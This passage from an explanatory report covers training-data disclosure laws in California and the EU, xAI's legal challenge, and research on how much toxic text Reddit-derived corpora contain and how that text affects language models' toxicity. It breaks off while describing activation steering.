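Even under a stricter reading of AB 2013, developers wouldn't have to disclose what share of their training data is toxic. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out that the law doesn't require them to report on bias or on what they did to reduce it. The closest topic it covers is cleaning and processing. A developer that removed hostile subreddits would have to explain, at a high level, that it had filtered the data and why, but wouldn't have to measure what remained.

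### xAI's challenge

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets are valuable precisely because they are not public, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law (1)* (2025).

The company also argues that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects people and companies from compelled speech as well as censorship. Its case depends heavily on which legal test applies. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. California wants a more lenient test for factual disclosures about products. It argues that the summaries help people compare AI systems and work out where their biases might come from. According to Popular AI,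 xAI also claims that the law is too vague and that forcing the company to reveal trade secrets would amount to taking its property without compensation.

In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement of California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case continues. He treated the summaries the law requires as commercial speech and applied a legal test whose strictness fell between those the parties wanted. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law (1)* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

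xAI appealed. In its opening brief, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), it contended that the judge had acknowledged that "consumer curiosity" was not a good enough reason for the law, and that this was the only reason California had offered. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the duty to disclose remained in force.

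The appeal concerns only temporary relief, but its reasoning could affect other laws. According to LawAI, xAI wants to confine the lenient test to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. If the courts accept that, LawAI expects legal trouble for two AI safety laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and possibly for ordinary disclosure rules in finance and environmental law. If California wins, readers will keep the summaries they already have, which would become more useful only if the state or a later court interpreted "high-level" as requiring more detail than OpenAI thinks it does.

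### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the European market, including providers of open-source models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must use, with sections on the model and the overall size of its data, the data sources, and some aspects of processing.

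The section on crawled websites matters most for Reddit. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must name their crawlers, give the period of collection, describe the content, and list the top 10% of domains they scraped. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Reddit is one of the largest text sites on the web, so a provider that crawled it at scale would almost certainly have to list it.

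The dates are staggered:

- Since 2 August 2025, a provider must publish the summary by the time it releases a new model.
- Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce this, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
- Providers have until 2 August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025.

Five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review of the 39 summaries it had found. None of the providers had named the specific websites they crawled. The review uses the example of Reddit, which sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments to train Claude. The lab found no scraped domains listed in Anthropic's summaries.

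The lab also found that most providers listed Common Crawl without giving the version. The name alone is of very little use to researchers, because Common Crawl publishes separate, dated collections that anyone can download. If they knew the date, researchers could count the Reddit pages in the right collection, which would at least set an upper limit on how many Reddit pages the provider got from Common Crawl.

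By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 public summaries of training content and believed that another 46 models needed one. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, using a method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI scored above C+ for transparency. The summary for GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. The top grades went to much smaller organisations, including the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, a public research project.

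Legal disclosure requirements have added a little information about training data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* reproduces Anthropic's 2025 description of the Claude 4 training data as a mix of public web pages, non-public data from third parties, paid contractors' work, opted-in users' data and synthetic data. In the EU summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) added a crawling period, March 2024 to July 2026. According to the evaluators' notes in the AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5*, Common Crawl was the only dataset Anthropic named in that summary. Neither disclosure clarifies Reddit's contribution.

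Enforcement may improve these disclosures. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the AI Office has sent more than 30 providers requests for information on security and copyright. The AI Accountability Lab reports that the office is also looking into the summaries. An obvious place to start would be any summary that lists no domain names in the field for them.

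But some of the vagueness comes from the form. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the AI Office for settling on broad ranges for the size and composition of datasets, when the paper's authors had proposed exact figures. The form also has a field on the removal of illegal content but none on toxic content, most of which is legal. A provider could therefore fill in every field honestly and list reddit.com among its domains without telling readers how much Reddit text it used, which subreddits the text came from or what share of it was toxic.

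### Reasons, secrets and cost

Better lists of a dataset's contents might not solve the problem. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that knowing what a dataset includes reveals little about why its makers included it or how anyone could contest that choice. People build datasets by trial and error, then write documentation that makes the process look orderly. The disclosures also omit how a company's crawler chooses which pages to visit, even though research on crawlers suggests these choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites.

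A summary of data sources would not show that Dolma's Reddit karma threshold followed WebText's, or that explanations from a subreddit helped to choose Olmo 3's web pages.

Orr is less convincing when he doubts that more granular disclosure, in its current form, would produce accountability. Gehman and colleagues could study WebText's toxic pages only because they had the documents. Nobody could do the same for GPT-6 Astra, however well OpenAI explained its reasons. Outsiders need to know what the training data contains before the reasons can help explain it, and Google's Data Cards had room for both.

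Developers' most serious objection to disclosing training data is that it would reveal trade secrets. In its motion to block California's disclosure law, xAI said that the disclosures would give competitors a "roadmap" to its models, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. xAI later argued that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect. The worry has some basis, since outsiders recreated WebText from OpenAI's description of it.

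However, that argument applies better to a detailed recipe than to summary figures or a list of sources. A rival would gain little from learning that 2% of a corpus scored as toxic, or that the corpus contained Reddit, which every AI company already knows about. California's lawyers responded that xAI had not identified any specific secret that the law would force it to publish. xAI has since filled in the EU's form for Grok 4.5. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, reports that it ticked the largest size band for text, images, audio and video, and all six categories of source. xAI can fairly reply that EU law left it no choice, but it is hard to see how a competitor could use those answers.

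Copyright gives companies another reason not to disclose their training data, since a detailed list of it could become evidence in a lawsuit. Orr thinks litigation has encouraged secrecy. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that in December 2025, OpenAI's copyright policy counsel urged California legislators not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. He wanted them to regulate particular uses of AI, such as deepfakes.

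In *AI Model Facts*, written for the investment firm a16z, Perault argues that many disclosure rules do little for users and could overwhelm startups with compliance work. Small companies have fewer lawyers, and documenting an old corpus can be very difficult if nobody kept records. The EU allows for this by letting providers of models from before August 2025 leave gaps if they explain them. But in the Dublin grading, small and public organisations wrote the best summaries, while some of the richest companies in the world wrote mediocre ones. The grades suggest that money isn't the main obstacle, though they don't prove that disclosure is cheap for everyone, because those small developers often train on open data and have less to hide.

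### Ingredients and effects

Even if a data card listed every subreddit, filter and discarded comment, the share of text it reported as toxic would depend on the classifier. The card would also need to give the classifier's version and threshold, and ideally include a sample that people had checked by hand.

The harder problem is predicting a model's behaviour from its training text. Suppose one data card describes a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 2% of them in toxic documents, and another describes a corpus of 1 trillion tokens, 4% of them in toxic documents. The first corpus contains 200 billion tokens of toxic documents, five times as many as the second, but at half the concentration. Neither card shows which corpus would produce a model that insults people more often. That depends on whether amount or concentration matters more, what the model learns from the rest of the corpus, and whether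 the toxic documents are full of slurs or are novels with some swearing.

A model's harmful behaviour also depends on what the developer did after pretraining. The base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B share a pretraining corpus, so a data card for that corpus would be the same for both, but Zhang and colleagues found the base version far more toxic.

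## What harmful material have audits found in Reddit-derived corpora?

Data cards rarely give the toxic share of a corpus, so researchers have measured it themselves when they could get the text. Gehman and colleagues did the first large audit of this kind, on WebText and OpenWebText, which have about 8 million documents each. By Perspective's scores, 4.3% of WebText documents (roughly 344,000) and 2.1% of OpenWebText documents (roughly 168,000) were toxic.

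### Tracing pages to subreddits and news sites

Gehman and colleagues looked up OpenWebText's URLs in public archives of Reddit posts to find out which subreddits had linked to the pages. They checked those subreddits against a list of banned and quarantined ones that Reddit users had compiled. They also compared the pages' domains with ratings of news sites' factual reliability from a 2018 study by Baly and colleagues.

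WebText's documents have no web addresses, so the audit matched them with copies in OpenWebText by comparing their text. It broke each document into all its runs of five characters, then divided the number of distinct runs that two documents shared by the number that appeared in either. A result of 0.9 or more counted as a match. Suppose two copies of a news story have 1,000 distinct runs each and share 950 of them, because the site changed its footer between downloads. Together they have 1,050 distinct runs, and 950 / 1,050 is just over 0.9, so they match. Comparing every possible pair of documents across the two corpora would take about 64 trillion comparisons, so the audit first used a faster, approximate method to pick out likely pairs.

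Users of banned or quarantined subreddits had shared at least 212,000 of the 8 million OpenWebText documents, which Gehman and colleagues report as 3%. These documents were toxic substantially more often than the rest.

An audit of WebText found at least 63,000 documents that users had shared on subreddits that Reddit had banned or quarantined. At least 40,000 had appeared on r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump subreddit that Reddit had quarantined, and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights, a white nationalist subreddit that it had banned.

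Unreliable news sites were less common in OpenWebText than reliable ones, but they tended to have a larger share of toxic pages. The rank correlation between a site's reliability and its toxic share was −0.35, a modest tendency with many exceptions. Of the WebText documents that could be matched and rated, at least 272,000, or 12%, came from sites with low or mixed reliability.

### Which figures are minimums

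The counts of shared pages are minimums because Gehman and colleagues could match only about 29% of WebText's documents. The archives and reliability ratings also had gaps. If the unmatched documents came from hostile subreddits as often as the matched ones, the count of 63,000 would rise to about 220,000. Nobody can check this estimate without the missing addresses, and the matched documents may not be typical.

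Gehman and colleagues also describe their toxicity estimates as lower bounds, but that is less certain because Perspective's errors can make the 4.3% figure too high or too low.

WebText scored twice as high as its replica, OpenWebText, which is odd because OpenAI had used a blocklist of offensive subreddits and the replica's builders had not. However, a subreddit blocklist only filters links by where they were posted, so it cannot remove an abusive page that somebody posted to an allowed subreddit, even if the page was also posted to a blocked one. The corpora also cover different periods, and OpenWebText leaves out pages of fewer than 128 tokens. Short pages may score higher because a single insult makes up more of the text, but no one seems to have tested whether this explains the gap.

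The gap also varies across the kinds of harmful text that Perspective scores, and OpenWebText is worse on some of them. More of its documents contain identity attacks (5.5%, against 5.0% in WebText) and threats (5.5% against 4.2%). The largest difference in the other direction is in severe toxicity, at 1.4% for OpenWebText and 4.1% for WebText. All eight of WebText's figures fall between 4.1% and 5.0%, which is surprisingly uniform for categories as different as flirtation and threats. Perhaps WebText contains a block of unusual pages, such as pornography or garbled text, that score highly in every category.

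### OpenWebText and other corpora

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) ran the same tools on ten corpora in *What's In My Big Data?*, so the corpora's toxicity rates can be compared. They checked each sentence with a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia and Twitter, and counted a document as toxic if the classifier flagged even one sentence. They also searched for words on a list of offensive terms. The table gives their results for five of the corpora.

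| Corpus | Documents with a flagged sentence | Documents with a listed word | Median length in tokens | Offensive terms for minorities, per million tokens | Other offensive terms, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 16.5% | 13.8% | 634 | 19 | 458 |
| OSCAR, from Common Crawl | 9.6% | 9.0% | 423 | 19 | 495 |
| RedPajama, a mix of web pages and other sources | 10.3% | 7.9% | 514 | 15 | 276 |
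| C4, from Common Crawl | 5.8% | 0.01% | 227 | 1 | Almost none |
| S2ORC, academic papers | 10.5% | 16.6% | 4,538 | 2 | 134 |

OpenWebText is the most toxic of the ten corpora by the classifier's measure, with almost three times C4's rate of flagged documents. But its documents are much longer, and a longer document has more chances to contain a flagged sentence. If C4's documents were 2.8 times as long, to match OpenWebText's median, and flagged sentences occurred at random, the chance of a document having none would fall from 0.942 to 0.942^2.8, or about 0.85. C4's rate would then be about 15%, close to OpenWebText's 16.5%. This rough calculation probably overstates the effect of length, because abusive sentences tend to cluster in the same documents, but length could still account for much of the gap.

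Counting offensive terms per million tokens corrects for document length. By that measure, OpenWebText is almost the same as OSCAR, which was not selected using Reddit votes. C4 has far fewer offensive terms because it was filtered with a blocklist of rude words. Word lists can still mislead. A larger share of the academic papers than of OpenWebText's pages contain a listed word, presumably because the papers are long and some of the words have technical uses.

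Elazar and colleagues also measured the sentiment of sentences that mention different groups. Most terms appeared in neutral or mildly positive sentences, but sentences with terms containing the word "black" were more negative in every corpus they tested. The sentiment for each term varied little between corpora, so this bias isn't limited to pages that Reddit users chose.

### Reddit's own posts and comments

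Corpora such as Dolma contain text that Reddit users wrote themselves, and the rates of harmful material in that text come from studies of the site. Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, collected 2.2 billion comments from January 2020 to June 2021. They kept English comments of 15 to 300 characters and excluded adult subreddits, where the classifier had mistaken consensual sexual talk for abuse. They counted a comment as toxic if its severe toxicity score was above 0.8 and its author had posted at least one comment that scored above 0.9. By this rule, 14 million comments (0.8%) were toxic. From a manual review, they estimated that 63% of these were insults, 14% attacked someone's identity and 5.5% were threats of violence.

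Hanley and Durumeric (2025), in *Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices*, studied the same 18 months with the same 0.8 threshold but no condition on the author, and found that 1.26% of comments were toxic. The rate was 1.55% under links to unreliable news sites and 1.24% under links to reliable ones. Part of that difference comes from the subreddits where people post unreliable news, but even within the same subreddit, toxicity was higher under unreliable links.

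*Investigating toxicity changes of cross-community redditors from 2 billion posts and comments* (Almerekhi et al., 2022) found far higher rates. The researchers paid people to label about 10,000 comments from r/AskReddit as nontoxic, slightly toxic or highly toxic. They then trained a classifier on the labels and ran it on 16 years of posts and comments by people who were active in several large subreddits. It rated 17.6% of comments and 9.3% of posts as toxic. Most of these were only slightly toxic, a label the workers had given to a comment swearing about people without Facebook accounts. The classifier rated 6.1% of comments and 2.1% of posts as highly toxic.

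None of these figures can be applied directly to a training corpus. Dolma accepts only comments of at least 500 characters, which excludes every comment behind the 0.8% and 1.26% figures. Its vote threshold and toxicity classifiers further change which comments remain. Rates measured on short comments can't show whether long, popular comments are less abusive, though they may well be.

### Newer open corpora

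FineWeb, an open corpus filtered from Common Crawl, is newer than OpenWebText or C4. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to judge a million pages each from FineWeb, C4 and unfiltered Common Crawl. They told it to separate toxic pages, which promote harm, from topical pages, which discuss it neutrally, such as a news report on a riot or a medical article on self-harm.

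| Corpus | Toxic pages | Topical pages | Pages toxic for hate or violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.3% |

In Common Crawl, more than half of the toxic pages are sexual, and in FineWeb the largest group concerns self-inflicted harm, which includes extreme dieting. Hateful and violent pages, the usual worry about Reddit, are a small minority in all three corpora. Mendu and colleagues don't give rates for individual websites, so their audit can't show how much of the toxic material came from Reddit.

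GPT-4o was also least reliable on hate. Mendu and colleagues compared its labels with those of two experts on 491 pages. The experts agreed with 73% of GPT-4o's toxic labels for hate or violence, and GPT-4o found only 61% of the pages the experts had put in that category. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to pages that report hateful statements without endorsing them.

Even corpora meant to resemble a child's experience of language can contain abusive text. Researchers in the BabyLM competition train models on no more than 100 million words, and the standard corpus consists largely of speech to children, books, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports a hand check of 200 sentences from this corpus that a classifier had flagged as toxic. The vast majority did contain slurs or very aggressive language. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*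 (2026) reports that the organisers have since released a detoxified version, and cites an analysis that found the original more toxic than the corpora used to train larger models such as Google's BERT.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

The methods behind these percentages differ too much to justify ranking the figures or concluding that Reddit comments are much cleaner or much dirtier than the web.

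| Text | Unit | Rule for calling it toxic | Toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText, Gehman and colleagues | Whole document | Perspective toxicity of at least 0.5 | 2.1% |
| OpenWebText, Elazar and colleagues | Whole document | At least one sentence flagged by another classifier | 16.5% |
| GPT-1's books corpus, Gehman and colleagues | Sentence | Perspective toxicity of at least 0.5 | 9.1% |
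| Reddit comments, Kumar and colleagues | Short comment | Severe toxicity above 0.8, from an author who had exceeded 0.9 | 0.8% |
| Reddit comments, Hanley and Durumeric | Short comment | Severe toxicity above 0.8 | 1.26% |
| Reddit comments, Almerekhi et al. | Comment | Slightly or highly toxic, by their own classifier | 17.6% |
| FineWeb, Mendu and colleagues | Web page | GPT-4o judges that it promotes any of five harms | 3.9% |

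The two results for OpenWebText differ by a factor of almost eight, although the corpus is essentially the same, partly because toxicity was measured over different units of text. If a classifier checks each sentence, one angry quotation is enough for a 2,000-word article to count as toxic, but the same quotation may hardly affect a score for the whole article. The 9.1% for books is a share of sentences, not of books. Under Elazar and colleagues' rule, nearly every novel with a foul-mouthed character would count as toxic.

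The threshold matters even more. Kumar and colleagues tried several on comments by accounts that had exceeded 0.9 at least once, and found that 3.9% of the comments counted as toxic at a threshold of 0.5 but only 0.09% at 0.9. In a hand-checked sample, 79% of the comments flagged at 0.9 were toxic, compared with 56% at 0.5.

But a strict threshold also misses most of the abuse. The accuracy figures Kumar and colleagues report for a separate set of 16,000 human-rated comments imply that a threshold of 0.9 caught only about 1% of those that most raters considered at least moderately toxic. They accepted this because they wanted to study abusive accounts without wrongly including innocent ones. Their 0.8% therefore understates how often Reddit users are rude, and the 17.6% from Almerekhi et al. is a poor estimate of how often they are hateful.

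Similar percentages can be just as misleading. WebText's 4.3% is close to Common Crawl's 4.1%, but Perspective was used to score rudeness, while GPT-4o was also used to identify drug markets and dangerous diets. A fair comparison needs the same classifier, threshold and unit of text for every corpus, as in the study by Elazar and colleagues. Ideally, it would also match documents by length.

### Can an audit show that Reddit is to blame?

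The 40,000 pages shared on r/The_Donald are probably the most striking result in these audits, but users may have shared those pages elsewhere too. If a newspaper article appeared on both r/The_Donald and r/politics, Gehman and colleagues' count would include it, even though blocking r/The_Donald would not have kept it out of WebText.

Many of the pages were probably ordinary news, since almost all of the most common domains in OpenWebText are news sites. In Hanley and Durumeric's data, users linked to unreliable news sites in 9,462 subreddits, and 91% of these also had links to reliable news sites. Across Reddit, links to reliable sites outnumbered links to unreliable ones by about 12 to 1, though automated news feeds posted many of them.

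Hostile subreddits also account for too few pages to explain most of the toxic text. OpenWebText has about 168,000 toxic documents, and users of banned or quarantined subreddits shared at least 212,000 documents, toxic or not. Those subreddits could have supplied half of the toxic documents only if about 40% of what they shared was toxic. That seems unlikely for a collection with so much news in it, although the required percentage would be lower if they shared more than 212,000 documents.

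A high toxicity score also doesn't show what a page is arguing. One of Gehman and colleagues' examples from r/The_Donald scores 0.84 and contains crude insults about Melania Trump. The surrounding text accuses the political left of tolerating misogyny against conservative women, so the writer seems to be voicing the insults to condemn them. Calling the page hate speech would be a mistake, although a model could still learn the insults from it.

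Gehman and colleagues suggest that WebText and OpenWebText may reflect how common toxicity is online. They cite an earlier estimate of 0.1% to 3%, but it comes from a study of Twitter, and WebText's 4.3% is above that range. The close match between OpenWebText and OSCAR is better evidence for their explanation, because Elazar and colleagues measured both in the same way. The books and BabyLM corpora also show that developers can collect plenty of abusive language without using Reddit.

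The material could still be harmful. If a community shares thousands of accurate articles about crimes by immigrants and none about crimes by anyone else, every article could pass a toxicity classifier even though the selection is badly skewed. The presence of similar text in Common Crawl is little reassurance, because models trained on that text could learn the same behaviour. Researchers have to train models on the material to find out whether they do.

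## Does toxic training text make a model toxic?

Toxic training text does make base models more toxic. When researchers have added it to the training data, the models' output has become more toxic, and removing it has had the opposite effect. The effect on finished assistants is less clear. In one 2025 experiment, researchers trained small models on different amounts of toxic text and then tried to make them more polite. The models trained on some toxic text ended up less toxic than those trained on almost none.

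### Further training for GPT-2

Gehman and colleagues continued pretraining two copies of GPT-2 on about 150,000 OpenWebText documents, one on toxic documents and the other on non-toxic ones. The table gives each version's toxicity probability over 25 continuations.

| Version of GPT-2 | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| After more non-toxic text | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
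| After more toxic text | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

Unprompted samples all start from the same point, so each has the same chance of being toxic, and these probabilities can be converted into the share of samples that are toxic. That share was about 1.6% for the original model, 0.4% after further training on the non-toxic documents, and 10% after further training on the toxic ones. This is a large effect for 150,000 documents, given that GPT-2 had already been trained on about 8 million.

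Both sets of documents came from OpenWebText, so Reddit users had linked to all of them. GPT-2 became much more toxic or much less toxic depending on which set it was trained on. This is good evidence that toxic training text affects a model's toxicity, but it doesn't show that pages linked on Reddit are worse than other pages.

The model had also learned more than offensive words. When Gehman and colleagues blocked the original GPT-2 from writing any word on a list of slurs and swearwords, its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell only from 0.48 to 0.43.

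One result in the same paper seems to contradict this. Gehman and colleagues describe CTRL-Wiki as trained only on Wikipedia, yet its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 0.44, close to GPT-2's 0.48. If a model trained only on an encyclopedia were nearly as toxic as one trained on web text, toxic training text could hardly be the main cause of toxic output.

But the description is wrong, because the paper's account of its models shows that CTRL-Wiki is an ordinary web-trained model, CTRL, with a control token for Wikipedia's style placed before the prompt. CTRL's training text included OpenWebText. With the control token for web links instead, the same model had a toxicity probability of 0.50.

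The comparison therefore can't show what happens when a model learns only from Wikipedia. It does show that a style cue at the start of a prompt doesn't reliably prevent toxic output, because the rest of the prompt can outweigh it. With no prompt, the Wikipedia token made CTRL's output significantly less toxic than that of the other models, but it made little difference when CTRL had to finish half a sentence from a web page.

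### Filtering text before training

An ablation can show how a model would behave if it had never seen the toxic text, which continued pretraining can't. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing the age, filtering or sources of the text. For the toxicity experiments, they scored every document with Perspective and removed those above a threshold. They used a version of C4 that hadn't been filtered with its usual blocklist of rude words, so it contained more toxic text to remove.

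The table's figures for toxic and non-toxic prompts are toxicity probabilities over 25 samples, as percentages. The last column is the average share of toxic responses to prompts that mention a gender, race or religion.

| Documents removed from C4 | Text kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Prompts about groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the least toxic (below 0.06) | 92.2% | 87.8% | 49.6% | 4.8% |
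| None | 100% | 84.6% | 41.8% | 3.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 40.3% | 3.1% |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | 71.3% | 34.8% | 2.4% |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | 65.2% | 30.0% | 1.8% |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | 55.0% | 19.8% | 1.2% |

Each stricter filter produced a less toxic model. When Longpre and colleagues instead removed the least toxic 8% of C4 (top row), toxic output rose, so removing text does not by itself make a model less toxic. Models trained on the Pile, a corpus made from 22 sources, showed a similar but weaker pattern.

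The filters had to be strict to achieve this. A threshold of 0.9 removed about 5% of the text and barely changed the results for non-toxic prompts. Halving the toxicity probability on those prompts required discarding 39% of C4, most of which was not abusive. The filtered models also became worse at recognising toxic text, and at the strictest threshold their scores on four tests fell by an average of 5.2%.

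These results call for caution because Perspective was used both to select the training text and to score the output. If it wrongly marks a dialect as toxic, a filter based on it will remove text in that dialect from the corpus, the model will write less of it, and Perspective will score the output as less toxic. The same problem affects the GPT-2 experiment. It probably doesn't explain effects this large, but some of the measured improvement may be a change of style. Longpre and colleagues also trained each model only once because of the cost, so small differences between rows may be noise.

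### Quality filters

Longpre and colleagues found that filtering training data for well-written pages made a model's output more toxic, although such a filter might be expected to remove abuse. They kept the 73% of C4 that scored highest on the quality classifier Google had built for PaLM and GLaM, which gives higher scores to pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and some selected websites. Toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts rose from 41.8% to 44.8%, and the share of toxic responses to prompts about groups rose from 3.4% to 4.3%. Averaged over their three measures, toxic output increased by 11%.

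Books offer a partial explanation. Those in the Pile had more profanity and sexual content than any other source, but they also had high quality scores. A classifier that gives edited prose high scores will keep a violent novel and discard a badly written but harmless advertisement.

This can't be the full explanation, because the reverse filter, which removed the best pages, also increased toxic output, by 9.7%. The size of the effect is uncertain too. For unfiltered C4 on the prompts about groups, Longpre and colleagues report 3.9% in their table for toxicity filters but 3.4% in their table for quality filters. With 3.9% as the baseline, the 11% increase would be only about 6%. We can safely conclude that this quality filter did not reduce toxic output, but the evidence that it made the model more toxic is weaker.

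Nor does the result carry over directly to the classifiers that learned from r/ExplainLikeImFive, because their developers used different examples of good text.

### Removing pages that Reddit users linked to

Longpre and colleagues also removed whole sources from the Pile, one at a time. One was OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts, so this is the closest thing to a direct test of how Reddit users' choice of pages affects a model.

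| Source removed | Share of the Pile | Average change in toxic output |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 6.9% | −6.2% |
| OpenWebText2 | 6.9% | −5.2% |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −2.1% |
| Legal documents | 9.0% | +0.8% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | +4.2% |

Removing the Reddit-linked pages reduced toxic output more than removing Common Crawl, even though the Pile has about four times as much Common Crawl text. But the effect was small in absolute terms. On non-toxic prompts, toxicity probability fell from 45.4% to 42.1%, and each figure comes from a single model. Two of the three measures also use prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, whose sentences came from OpenWebText, a collection of Reddit-linked pages. A model without those pages was trained on less text like these prompts, which may change how it continues them. A fairer comparison would use prompts from several sources.

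### Toxic posts and comments from Reddit

Unlike these experiments, the one in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) used text that Reddit users wrote. The researchers repeated the last four billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 1B, a small Allen Institute model trained on Dolma, but replaced about 5% of the text with Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter.

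Of the 212 million Reddit tokens in those documents, only 34 million were in sentences that the classifier labelled definitely toxic. Another 81 million were in doubtful sentences and 97 million in non-toxic ones. The definitely toxic sentences made up less than 1% of the text in that stretch of training, but the model still produced significantly more toxic output than the original OLMo on 2,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*.

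Wang and colleagues included a control that most studies lack. They trained another version on only the non-toxic Reddit sentences, to see whether Reddit's informal style was enough to raise toxicity scores. The version with the toxic sentences was significantly more toxic than this one too. They trained each version three times with different selections of Reddit text, and used one classifier to sort the documents and another, Perspective, to score the output. The study is the best evidence so far that toxic Reddit text makes a base model more toxic, and that non-toxic Reddit text doesn't have the same effect. Its main weakness is that all the Reddit text came at the end of pretraining, so the same amount spread over the whole corpus might have less effect.

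In another version of the experiment, the model read the toxic sentences, but the training procedure ignored its errors in predicting them. For example, if a comment says "You absolute moron. The fuse is behind the panel," the model learns to predict the advice with the insult in its context, but isn't trained to predict the insult. Models trained this way became better at recognising toxic text without becoming more toxic. The damage therefore seems to come much more from learning to predict abuse than from having it in the context.

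The instructions paired with toxic text can also matter. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned the base model Qwen-2-7B on 24,000 persuasive but toxic replies from r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people invite others to argue with them. In some runs, the training prompts included an explicit request for a mean or harassing reply. Four of the five such prompts led to less harassment in later tests than an existing method of limiting such side effects. This is probably because the request already elicits hostility, so training does less to make the model hostile in general. Reddit insults in a pretraining corpus usually come without such a request.

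### Toxic text and stereotypes

A model can also learn stereotypes from toxic text, even if it never repeats an insult. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* tested this by training small models on the BabyLM corpus, in which classifiers had flagged 3.39% of sentences as toxic or hateful. It measured bias with pairs of sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that doesn't, such as "The engineer fixed his car" and "The engineer fixed her car". A model with no preference would choose the stereotypical sentence half the time.

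Deleting the toxic sentences significantly reduced bias and slightly harmed the model's general performance. Deleting an equal number of non-toxic sentences from the original corpus instead harmed performance by about the same amount but reduced bias less, so the smaller corpus alone can't explain the improvement.

The researchers also had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, rewrite the toxic sentences politely. This reduced bias surprisingly little. They suspect that the rewriting introduced Llama's own biases into the corpus. Another possibility is that the rewritten sentences kept the stereotypes and lost only the rude words.

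The control experiment is imperfect because toxic sentences probably mention women, minorities and religions more often than random sentences do. Deleting them therefore also removes many mentions of the groups in the test. Deleting polite sentences about the same groups would have been a stricter comparison. The model also resembles Google's BERT, which fills in missing words rather than writing replies, and the researchers warn that such models can't stand in for chatbots.

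### After post-training

Post-training can hide much of what a base model learned, as it did in Llama 3.1 8B, so training on the least toxic corpus may not produce the least toxic assistant.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the effect of toxic training text using posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its lack of restrictions. They trained Olmo-1B models on the same 20 billion tokens of C4, adding enough 4chan posts to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the corpus. They trained two models on each mix, from different random starting points. Then they applied several methods of reducing toxicity to see which models responded best.

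One method was activation steering, which changes a model's internal calculations while it writes and leaves its parameters alone. It works like this:

1. As a model processes a token, each of its attention heads (small components that gather information from earlier tokens) produces a list of numbers called an activation. The Olmo model has 384 heads.
2. Researchers run texts that people have labelled toxic or non-toxic through the model, and record the activations.
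3. For each head, they train a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate the two groups with a straight boundary. This gives a direction in which activations tend to move as text becomes more toxic.
4. They choose the heads whose probes are most accurate, 30 in this case.
5. When the model writes, they push the activations of those heads the other way. In simplified form, an activation *a* becomes *a* − *αv*, where *v* is the toxic direction and *α* is the strength of the push.

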